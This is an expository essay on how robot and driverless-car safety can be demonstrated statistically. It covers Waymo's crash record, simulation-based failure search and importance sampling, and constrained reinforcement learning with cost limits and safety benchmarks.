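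In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

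This arithmetic still holds, but the RAND study assumed a fleet of 100 cars, and one company now operates far more.

### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Earlier in its growth, Waymo put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, about ten times that of RAND's imaginary fleet. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

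| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles in the same counties and leave out freeways. Waymo also weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of matching in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

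People don't report every crash to the police, but US regulators require operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for this, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they were.

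Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made their own comparison of crash rates. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. After exclusions, only 22% of the remaining incidents qualified, even counting doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

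The overall reduction is 68%, but the results vary widely by city. IIHS reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes in different years, and Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with the whole urban area rather than with the districts where it drives most. It seems well established that Waymo's cars crash less often, but how much less depends on which crashes are counted and which drivers they are compared with.

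The comparison group is everyone who drives there, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers. Its cities also have little snow. So the record supports a claim about replacing the present mix of drivers in those cities, but a regulator could not use it to predict how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

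There is also less evidence about severe crashes, because they are rarer. Waymo's rates imply about 180 crashes with any injury but only about three with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three such crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.03 per million miles, which is still far below the human rate of 0.21. The evidence on deaths alone is less clear, because Waymo's latest summary counts them together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million.

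Even with these limits, driverless cars are the best argument that evidence from the field can be enough. The fleet has driven so far that chance cannot explain the difference in injuries, and showing this required no proof about the cars' neural networks. A fleet this large can also test software updates quickly. If a new release drove about 14 million miles without a serious crash, that would show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, and the fleet covers that distance in under four weeks.

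But the evidence came only after the public had shared the road with the cars. Waymo says its crash record does not establish whether the system is "safe enough". It decides that before each release through a separate safety case, then uses the record to check the decision. The Uber and Cruise programmes shut down before they could build up such a record. Teoh and colleagues recall that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

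### Why few other robots can do the same

A large fleet can sometimes supply enough runs. A thousand household robots that each do 20 tasks a day complete 2,995 tasks in under four hours and 3 million in 150 days. If they all ran the same policy and someone recorded every collision, the manufacturer could check a bound of 0.001 on the first day of sales.

Neither condition is likely to hold. In the scheme that Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella proposed, each owner adjusts the robot at home, so after a while there are a thousand policies with 20 runs a day each. Collisions in a kitchen also leave no public record. The law requires driverless car crashes to be reported, and sensors record them, but Teoh and colleagues could still calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other operator publishes usable mileage. The robot runs would also cover only a thousand homes. Even if none of those homes has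 a dangerous feature like the glass door, up to 0.3% of all homes may have one.

A household robot also lacks a human benchmark. Police have counted car crashes for decades, but nobody knows how often a person carrying a cup across a kitchen bumps into a child. Waymo only has to do better than existing drivers, but without a comparable number for households, the robot's manufacturer has to defend an absolute bound such as 0.001.

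For specialised machines, the obstacle is the number of runs needed. An inspection robot that enters a damaged nuclear plant once a week would need more than 57 years to complete 2,995 missions, and the plant would change during that time. Its developers will have to do most of their runs in simulation.

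## Evidence from simulation and the search for failures

A simulator computes what would happen if a robot ran its policy in a modelled kitchen, street or power plant. Nobody gets hurt, thousands of simulations can run at once, and the tester controls every source of randomness, including the floor's friction and a person's next step.

Testers can control the conditions in a simulator, which allows three kinds of test. Plain sampling draws conditions as often as they would occur in use and counts the failures to estimate the risk. Falsification uses a program to search for failures, and any failure it finds is a counterexample. Importance sampling makes failures artificially common, then corrects for this to estimate the risk of failures too rare to count. Each result describes the simulated robot and applies to the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

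### Counting simulated failures

If k of N independent runs fail, plain sampling estimates the risk p as k/N. The typical relative error (one standard deviation) is √((1 − p)/(pN)). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p runs, which would produce about 100 failures. That is 100,000 runs for a risk of one in a thousand and 100 million for a risk of one in a million. Three million runs without a failure would support an upper bound of about one in a million, but they would not measure the risk itself.

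*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.00036 for a simulated four-legged robot, or about one failure in 2,800 runs. Observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. Each run can also be slow. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of learned drivers on simulated race tracks, where a run took up to a minute. At a minute each, 100 million runs would take one processor about 190 years.

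### Searching for a counterexample

In falsification, the tester defines a score, such as the smallest distance between a robot arm and an obstacle, and an optimiser changes the starting position, disturbances and sensor errors to lower the score. If it finds a failure, engineers can replay the recorded failure and fix it.

One counterexample disproves the claim that a robot never collides, but it usually doesn't disprove a bound on the robot's collision risk. Sinha and colleagues call it trivial to show that failures exist in an unstructured environment such as a city street, and argue that how often they occur matters more.

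Adaptive stress testing goes some way towards frequency by looking for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

where E is the set of failure states and the a's are the disturbances that the tester controls, not the robot's own actions. For the arm with q = 0.5, the likeliest collision is to go direct and hit the obstacle, with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Failing one detour first, then going direct and colliding has a probability of only 0.0005. The likeliest path alone is ten times the bound of 0.001, so here a single counterexample does refute the bound. The reverse doesn't hold. If the likeliest collision had a probability of 0.0001, a hundred others like it could still add up to 0.01.

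Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning for this search and applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. A variant looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't, which helps when comparing an old version with a new one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than a tree search, and that those failures were more likely to occur. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observe that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same type. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

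A guided search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Random runs without failures support a bound on the risk, but a guided search doesn't, because each run depends on the earlier ones and the conditions aren't sampled at their natural frequency. The search may also miss failures that its score doesn't reflect. If the score is the distance to the obstacle, for example, it doesn't guide the optimiser towards conditions where low sun blinds the camera and the gripper drops a glass.

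A proof covers every condition in its model, including those that no search would test, but like a search in simulation, it doesn't cover conditions outside the model. Sinha and colleagues took a controller whose formal proof assumed a standing start, let the starting speed vary slightly, and measured a failure rate of 1.6 in 100,000.

### Making failures common

In importance sampling, the tester changes the simulator's probabilities so that failures happen often, then weights each failure to correct for the change. If a run τ has probability P(τ) in deployment and G(τ) in the altered simulator, its weight is w(τ) = P(τ)/G(τ). The tester estimates the risk by adding up the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs.

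Suppose the tester raises the arm's chance of a collision at N from 0.02 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The other probabilities cancel, so each collision has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

| | Unaltered simulator | Altered simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that end in a collision | 0.0105 | 0.263 |
| Weight of a collision | 1 | 0.04 |
| Expected estimate | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| Variance of one run's result | 0.01042 | 0.00031 |
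| Runs for a typical error of 10% | 9,400 | 280 |

The variance and the number of runs needed both fall about 34-fold. This was easy because the arm has only one dangerous moment. If the tester alters the probabilities at 200 time steps, the weight is a product of 200 ratios, and a few runs with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. The variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities unless the altered probabilities suit the problem well (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

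Sinha and colleagues move towards failure in stages rather than in one large jump. A one-in-a-million risk can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the stage before. The first stage might be coming within a metre of the obstacle, and the second coming within half a metre. In the ideal case, with independent runs at each stage, about 5,400 runs per stage would bring the overall error to 10%. That is about 32,000 runs in total, compared with 100 million without the stages.

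The paper's own experiments used 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls. Two learned racing drivers had nearly the same average score, 903 and 899, so a developer who looked only at averages would have had no reason to prefer either. However, one scored disastrously low in about 25 races per million and the other in about 9.5. The staged estimates of these risks still had typical errors of roughly 48% and 35%, compared with about 100% for plain sampling.

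### How an altered simulator can miss a failure

The correction works only if every failure that can happen in use can still happen in the altered simulator. Suppose the tester makes the arm always go direct from F and always collide at N. Every run then ends in a collision with weight 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so every run gives the same estimate. That estimate is 5% too low because it omits collisions that happen after the arm tries a detour, fails and then goes direct. Since the runs agree perfectly, the tester sees no sign of the error.

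Delecki and colleagues saw a much larger error of this kind in a study of four simulated systems. One was a controlled pendulum that is pushed at random and fails if it tips more than 45 degrees to either side. The others were a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, a system that keeps aircraft apart, and an F-16 autopilot that pulls up before hitting the ground. They gave each method 50,000 runs, repeated this ten times, and compared the estimates with the result of 10 million plain runs.

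The table compares plain sampling with two ways of learning the altered probabilities. The cross-entropy method learned one distribution of disturbances for each time step, regardless of the system's state. Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the distribution from the current state.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, plain sampling | Average error, cross-entropy | Average error, state-dependent |
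|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.90 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft separation | 2.23 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 autopilot | 6.59 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

For the pendulum, 50,000 plain runs contain about one failure on average, so estimates from them depend mostly on chance. The cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction, and its runs never included a fall the other way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points. Because they varied so little, a tester without the 10 million reference runs would probably have trusted them more than the scattered estimates from plain sampling, which are right on average over many repetitions. The state-dependent method pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, which produced both kinds of fall.

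*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the same problem in a test case with three separate failure regions. A method that rarely sampled far from its current guess missed the third region and underestimated the risk, while a distribution with heavier tails did better.

A common safeguard is to draw some of the test runs from normal conditions. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of their runs from a region where a learned model predicts failures and the rest from normal conditions. Any failure that can occur under normal conditions can then still be sampled, and no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit also lets them prove an upper bound on the risk instead of only estimating it.

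They tried this on a car that must brake behind another. They took distances and speeds that were safe in a simplified model, which assumed braking at 8 m/s², and tested them in a simulator where the car braked at only 3 m/s². With ten times as many runs, their bound came about ten times closer to the true risk, while a bound from plain sampling came only about three times closer.

This method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to certify a robot that never fails in the test. At 95% confidence, their bound is at least 8.6/N, so supporting a bound of 0.001 takes at least 8,600 runs, whereas plain testing takes 2,995 runs without a failure. The method is useful when failures occur and the tester wants to know the risk precisely. The certification company DNV, where one of the researchers works, adds in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the bound also depends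 on how well the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality.

### Tests built from scenarios

Developers of driverless cars often test with a catalogue of difficult scenarios, such as a car cutting in on a wet road, and vary the speeds and distances in each. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this practice has no sound rule for when to stop and gives no estimate of the remaining risk. There are too many possible combinations to test them all. Developers can instead set a coverage target, such as every pairing of road type and weather, but reaching it only shows which conditions the tests included.

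To estimate risk from scenario tests, one multiplies the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs in use, then adds up the results. The tests supply the failure rates, but the frequencies have to come from another source. For a household robot, these would include how often a child runs past while the robot is carrying a hot drink.

Testing on difficult scenarios does not always find the important faults sooner than random driving does. Suppose a developer divides the tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and the car has one fault, which occurs in only one type. If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, the scenario tests cover it ten times as often as random driving would. If it makes up 20%, they cover it a twentieth as often. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about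 once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults without making the product noticeably safer.

Random sampling avoids these problems, provided the tester can sample from the conditions of use. Scenario tests still seem better for finding faults that engineers already suspect.

### What a bound from simulated runs promises

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) show how to turn any set of simulated runs into bounds that hold for any policy and any physics. If k of n runs fail, the bound is the highest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ, the permitted error rate. For example, three failures in 100 runs give a bound of 7.6% at 95% confidence. When no runs fail, this is the same calculation as the one for clean runs in the previous section.

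The method also covers quantities such as contact force. After 2,995 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of all runs stay at or below the largest force measured in the test. This result does not limit the force in the remaining 0.1%. Vincent and colleagues also bound the average over the worst cases, but the tester must know the maximum possible force in advance.

The bounds were tested on simulated walking and swimming robots. Each bound used 100 runs and a permitted error rate of 20%, and over 1,000 repetitions the bounds failed no more often than that.

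They also correct for choosing the best of m policies, since a policy can come out best by luck. To keep the overall error rate at δ, they test each policy at the stricter rate 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). With five candidates and 95% confidence overall, each policy needs about 4,580 runs without a failure to support a bound of 0.001 on its failure probability, instead of 2,995.

All this assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real probabilities exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions never hold exactly in practice. Suppose a simulator gives the arm a collision chance of 0.001 at N when the real chance is 0.02. The simulated risk is then about 0.0005, half the permitted level, while the real arm collides at ten times the permitted level. A million runs would estimate the simulated risk to within about 4% but would not correct the simulator's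 error.

The robust version of the bound allows for simulator error by adding a tolerance α, the most by which the real risk is assumed to exceed the simulated risk. Vincent and colleagues tested tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 on a four-legged robot whose starting position varied more than in the simulator. The bounds held at the stated confidence level whenever the actual shift stayed within the tolerance.

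Tolerances of this size suit a robot that may fail one time in five. For the arm, a tolerance of 0.05 keeps the bound at or above 5%, fifty times the accepted risk. The tester could instead allow 0.0005 for the simulated risk and 0.0005 for the simulator's error. Bounding the simulated risk then takes 5,990 simulated runs without a failure, which is easy. But showing by counting alone that the real risk is at most 0.0005 higher takes thousands of real runs, which the simulator was meant to avoid.

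### Checking the simulator against real runs

Zhao and colleagues give an invented example of such a check. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but these data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. The check passes only with an improved simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs.

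The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%, but that interval describes the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the extra simulation doesn't narrow that range. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample will usually contain no rare failures, so its agreement with the simulator proves little. They think trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models.

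Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real runs to correct the simulator's results instead of only checking them. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real test in simulation and combines the scores:

estimate = average of (real − simulated) over the pairs + average of all simulated scores

The first term removes the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. A poor simulator only makes the differences vary more, which widens the interval.

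Badithela and colleagues tested whether a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate could do the same with other objects. They used 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding the simulated tests narrowed the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting an interval that narrow from real tests alone would have taken over 25% more real tests.

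For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, over 2,100 extra simulations reduced the number of real tests needed by about 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. Even 50,000 extra simulated runs could not narrow the interval below a limit set by the 60 pairs.

SureSim estimates average performance, and estimating the risk of rare harm would be much harder. If none of 60 real runs ends in a collision, the real collision risk could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, whatever the simulator shows.

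### Statistical checks before transfer to real robots

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, test the policy as part of training. Their program trains a policy in simulation, then tests it on new random starting states and disturbances. It adds any failures to the training set and trains again. Once a policy passes, the program enlarges the region of starting states and repeats. The paper claims with 99% confidence that the final policy breaks a safety limit or falls short of a stated performance level in at most 1% of scenarios from that region. By the formula for clean runs, this claim requires 459 scenarios without a failure.

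The 99% applies to a single check. A program that retrains after each failure and checks again gets many chances to pass by luck. If it checks 50 policies that are all slightly too dangerous, the chance that at least one passes is up to 39%, unless it applies a correction like that of Vincent and colleagues.

Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a four-rotor drone. The regions that passed were 6.14 and 224.04 times as large as those that a mathematical method had certified for a simpler controller. If these figures compare volumes, both regions are about 57% wider in each dimension, and the drone's figure is larger mainly because its state has twelve dimensions while the cart's has four. Four policies trained by ordinary and safety-oriented reinforcement learning failed the check on both machines. Even in the smaller regions, they broke safety limits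 in 2.6% to 13.7% of the cart's scenarios and 5.3% to 47.6% of the drone's.

On real hardware, the policies that had passed kept the pole balanced and flew the drone through a series of waypoints, even in the wind from a powerful fan. The mathematically certified controller failed to fly the drone in that wind. These demonstrations had far too few runs to confirm a 1% bound. The four reinforcement learning policies never ran on the hardware, so the experiments also don't show whether failing the check predicts failure in reality.

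Passing the check did not guarantee success elsewhere. Two drone policies from the first training stage had passed only for a smaller region, and neither could finish the course in a second, more detailed simulator. The course may have taken the drone outside the region the check covered, or the simulators may have differed too much. In either case, the 99% confidence applied only to the original simulator and the starting states sampled in it.

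## Evidence from training with several objectives

Besides testing a finished policy, developers can build safety into its training and cite that training as a reason to trust the robot. They can weight safety against speed, rank it above speed or set a limit on harm. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2014 that others had already shown such training to be insufficient. Experiments published since then allow a more precise assessment.

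### What a weight means

The simplest method adds the objectives together. For the arm, the learner minimises

expected steps + w × collision probability

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. It plays the same part as the collision penalty discussed earlier, so the arm goes direct when w is below about 122 and detours when it is above, and no weight singles out the mixture that just meets the bound of 0.001.

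The weight is an exchange rate between collisions and time, and it doesn't state a risk. Going direct saves 2.44 steps on average, so the arm accepts any collision chance below 2.44/w. The resulting risk therefore depends on the obstacle as well as the weight:

| Weight w | Risk if the chance of a collision at N is 0.002 | Risk if it is 0.01 | Risk if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
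| 150 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every nonzero risk in the table is above the bound. To keep the arm's risk within 0.001 whatever the obstacle, the designer needs a weight of at least 2.44/0.001, or about 2,444. That weight is only right for this detour. If the detour took ten steps instead of four, the direct route would save 9.11 steps and the weight would have to be about 9,111. In an unstructured environment, nobody knows in advance how much time the dangerous shortcuts will save.

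A large enough weight brings the arm's risk to zero, because a route without risk exists. This contradicts the general claim in *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning* that tuning the rewards cannot make the risk arbitrarily low. The claim is more plausible for a softmax policy, which always gives the direct route some probability.

A softmax policy can also reach the mixture that an exact optimiser misses. If the arm applies the softmax to the true optimal values, a weight of about 275 gives q = 0.045 with κ = 1, and a weight of about 198 does so with κ = 2. But a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can find such a weight only by trying several and measuring the risk each time. The evidence for safety then comes from the measurement, which needs as many runs as any other test.

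### Ranked objectives

Ranking the objectives avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. The learner first finds the policies with the lowest collision risk, then picks the fastest of them. With this method, the arm takes the detour.

Strict ranking can fail badly when every useful action carries some risk. Suppose the detour had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and the arm could also stand still. A strictly ranked learner would stand still forever, because no gain in speed can make up for any increase in risk. The usual remedy is to treat all risks up to the bound as equally good and compare the policies within it on speed alone. This turns the ranking into a constrained MDP.

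### Raising the weight until the risk is too high

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, let the learner find the weight. The user marks certain states as errors, such as a collision, and sets ω, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching one. The learner keeps separate estimates of the policy's value V, which is its expected total reward, and its risk ρ. It maximises

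ξV − ρ

and changes ξ in stages:

1. It sets ξ to 0 and learns a policy with the lowest risk it can find. If that risk is above ω, the task probably cannot meet the bound.
2. It raises ξ a little, which gives reward more influence, and learns again from the estimates it already has.
3. It repeats this until the estimated risk goes above ω, then keeps the best policy that stayed within the bound.

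On the arm, the method starts with the detour. When ξ passes 1/122 (about 0.008), it switches to the direct route, but it returns to the detour after finding that the direct route has a risk of 0.02. The result is safe but about 3% slower than the best mixture. Geibel and Wysotzki accept this kind of loss. They search only deterministic policies, to make the search efficient and keep the behaviour predictable. This restriction may be one reason for the complaint in the 2014 abstract that learning methods built for safety give deterministic policies.

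The first test was a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error cells, in which moves went in the wrong direction 21% of the time. The policy with the highest reward broke the bound of 0.13 when started from two of the 25 safe cells, while the method's policy met it from all 25.

Geibel and Wysotzki also controlled the outflow of a tank that feeds a chemical plant. The outflow had to stay near a target while the tank level stayed within limits. With a 10% chance of breaking the limits allowed, the learned controller had an average squared deviation of 0.020 from the target, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method that needed a mathematical model of the inflow. These figures average ten training runs, each followed by 1,000 test runs. In a harder version that also limited the concentrations of two substances, the learner's lowest risk was 0.062. They state that "no a priori performance guarantee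 can be given", and that users can only estimate a policy's performance after training it.

### Training with a limit

Most current methods adjust the weight continuously during training. They write the constrained problem as

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

where d is the limit and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps. The robot runs its current policy and the program measures the average cost C. The program then changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. Finally, it updates the multiplier:

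λ_new = max(0, λ_old + α(C − d))

The step size α sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises when the robot exceeds the cost limit and falls when the robot stays below it. This update is the core of PPO-Lagrangian, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists among several methods that maximise return under a limit on expected cost. The PID-Lagrangian variant also adjusts the multiplier according to the current excess and whether the cost is rising or falling.

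Such training can meet its limit on average and still end with a dangerous policy. Suppose the program training the arm finds the exact best policy for the current λ in every round. While λ is below 122, the arm goes direct, its risk is 0.02, and λ rises by 0.019α per round. Once λ passes 122, the arm detours and λ falls by only 0.001α per round. In the long run, the arm goes direct in one round out of 20, so its average risk is 0.02/20 = 0.001, exactly the limit. But the manufacturer ships the policy from a single round, and one time in 20 that policy has a risk of 0.02.

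Real training changes a policy gradually and can settle close to a mixture, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) describes such oscillation as a known weakness of these methods. The developer therefore has to check the exact weights deployed on the robot, as with a policy whose randomness has been removed.

### When the limit is the right one

Pathak and colleagues objected that the relation between rewards and a requirement in PCTL is unclear. For the arm's main requirement, Geibel and Wysotzki had already made the relation exact. As in the arm's constrained MDP, a collision costs 1 and ends the task, so without discounting,

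E[Σ_t c_t] ≤ 0.001 means the same as P≤0.001 [eventually collision]

The other two requirements from the arm example translate as well. For a collision within 20 steps, the program counts only the first 20 steps and includes the step number in the state. For reaching the goal without a collision, it gives a score of 1 for each success and requires an average of at least 0.95. PCTL also allows one probability bound inside another, such as a requirement that, with probability 0.99, the arm never enters a state from which its collision risk is above 0.001. This requirement has no equally simple translation into a single cost.

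A designer can therefore specify the right bound in constrained training, so the objection applies only to rewards weighted by hand. In a finite model with known probabilities, an exact solution to the constrained problem would be a policy that provably meets the bound.

### What still separates training from a guarantee

Researchers usually discount collisions over time, so late ones count for little. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts as only 0.049 of a collision. If all of a robot's collisions happened around that step, a discounted risk of 0.001 would correspond to a true risk of about 0.02. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that discounted risk understates the real risk. They learn with the discounted risk, which makes learning more stable, but choose the final weight using the undiscounted risk.

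Many training objectives also count violations instead of recording whether any occurred. If the expected number of collisions per task is at most 0.001, the probability of any collision is also at most 0.001. But a limit of two violations per task on average gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation, because it allows two in every task, or 20 in every tenth task and none in the others.

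A single total also lets the learner trade one kind of harm for another. Suppose brushing a cushion adds 1 to the total, hitting a person adds 10, and the limit is an average of 0.01 per task. The robot may then brush a cushion once in 100 tasks or hit a person once in 1,000, whichever saves more time. The designer can prevent this by giving each kind of harm its own limit and multiplier.

Even with the right cost function, the program has to estimate the cost from a limited number of runs. If it tries 40 tasks between updates, an arm that always goes direct has no collision in 45% of the batches, and each of those batches lowers the penalty for collisions. A single collision gives an estimate of 0.025, which is 25 times the limit. These errors average out over many updates, but one batch is too small to show whether the current policy meets a bound of 0.001. Neural networks add further errors.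 Geibel and Wysotzki mention that the learned network may not be optimal and that learning may never converge.

All of these problems can occur even if the robot works in exactly the conditions it trained in. If the conditions change, the limit on expected cost no longer applies, because that cost was an average over the training conditions.

### Aiming at the worst cases

Some methods try to improve on average-case training by training on the worst outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk, the average outcome over the worst share α of runs. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) cites two such methods, Worst Cases Policy Gradients and Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic.

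When the cost is 0 or 1, limiting the average cost over the worst fraction α of runs adds nothing to an ordinary constraint. If the collision probability x is at most α, that average is x/α, so limiting it to 0.1 over the worst 1% of runs is the same as requiring x ≤ 0.001. The measure becomes useful when severity varies, as with contact force, because two policies can have the same average force while one of them occasionally hits very hard.

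The designer also has to choose the right quantity. Geibel and Wysotzki tested a method on their tank that penalises bad outcomes in the total reward. Changing the method's caution setting had almost no effect on the risk. A controller that held the outflow at its target earned the highest possible reward in every run, so it looked perfectly reliable even though it let the tank level go outside its limits.

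*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) mentions stricter requirements that limit the probability of exceeding a cost budget or require practically every run to stay within it. Sauté, one of the methods tested, adds the remaining safety budget to the policy's observations, so the robot can become more careful as the budget shrinks. With a budget of zero collisions, the arm would have to detour every time.

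Tayal and Nambi use reachability analysis, a technique from control theory. They give each state a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safe distance, and train a network to predict the smallest margin the robot will reach if it behaves as safely as possible. Training improves only the task reward in states where the predicted margin is well above zero, and only safety in all other states. This removes the constant trade-off between the two in states predicted to be safe.

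Their method uses the safety margin at the worst moment of a run, but it averages over random outcomes. Suppose the margin is 1 in safe states and −1 in a collision. At N, the average for the next state is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96. The network would rate N as clearly safe, although the risk there is 20 times the arm's bound. A positive prediction therefore does not bound the probability of a collision, even if the network makes no mistakes. Tayal and Nambi present their safety results as empirical because the network learns from limited data.

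### Benchmarks with a cost limit

Much of the experimental work goes back to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019. Its robots, called Point, Car and Doggo, have to reach goals without running into unsafe areas (*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Safety Gym also supplied several constrained learning programs for comparison. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes it as one of the most popular benchmarks in the field.

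CRAX is a faster successor that runs on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues used it to compare seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They usually trained each method ten times from different random starting points, for 500 million steps each time, and then measured the final policy over 128 runs. No method was best across the tasks. Learning safely from camera images, which most household robots would have to do, "remains largely unsolved".

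This benchmark uses a weak definition of "safe": a policy qualifies if its average total cost per run is below 25. In tasks where each step in collision adds 1 to the cost, a robot could spend 24 steps of every run in collision and still qualify. The CRAX formulation also constrains discounted cost, while the published results use undiscounted cost. Benchmarks like this are good for comparing algorithms, but passing one is almost no evidence that a policy will cause at most one collision per thousand tasks.

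### Safety training for vision-language-action models

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions are a harder test. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated runs of 24 vision-language-action policies and checked them against limits on contact force, tilting a held object, moving bystander objects and similar events. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one.

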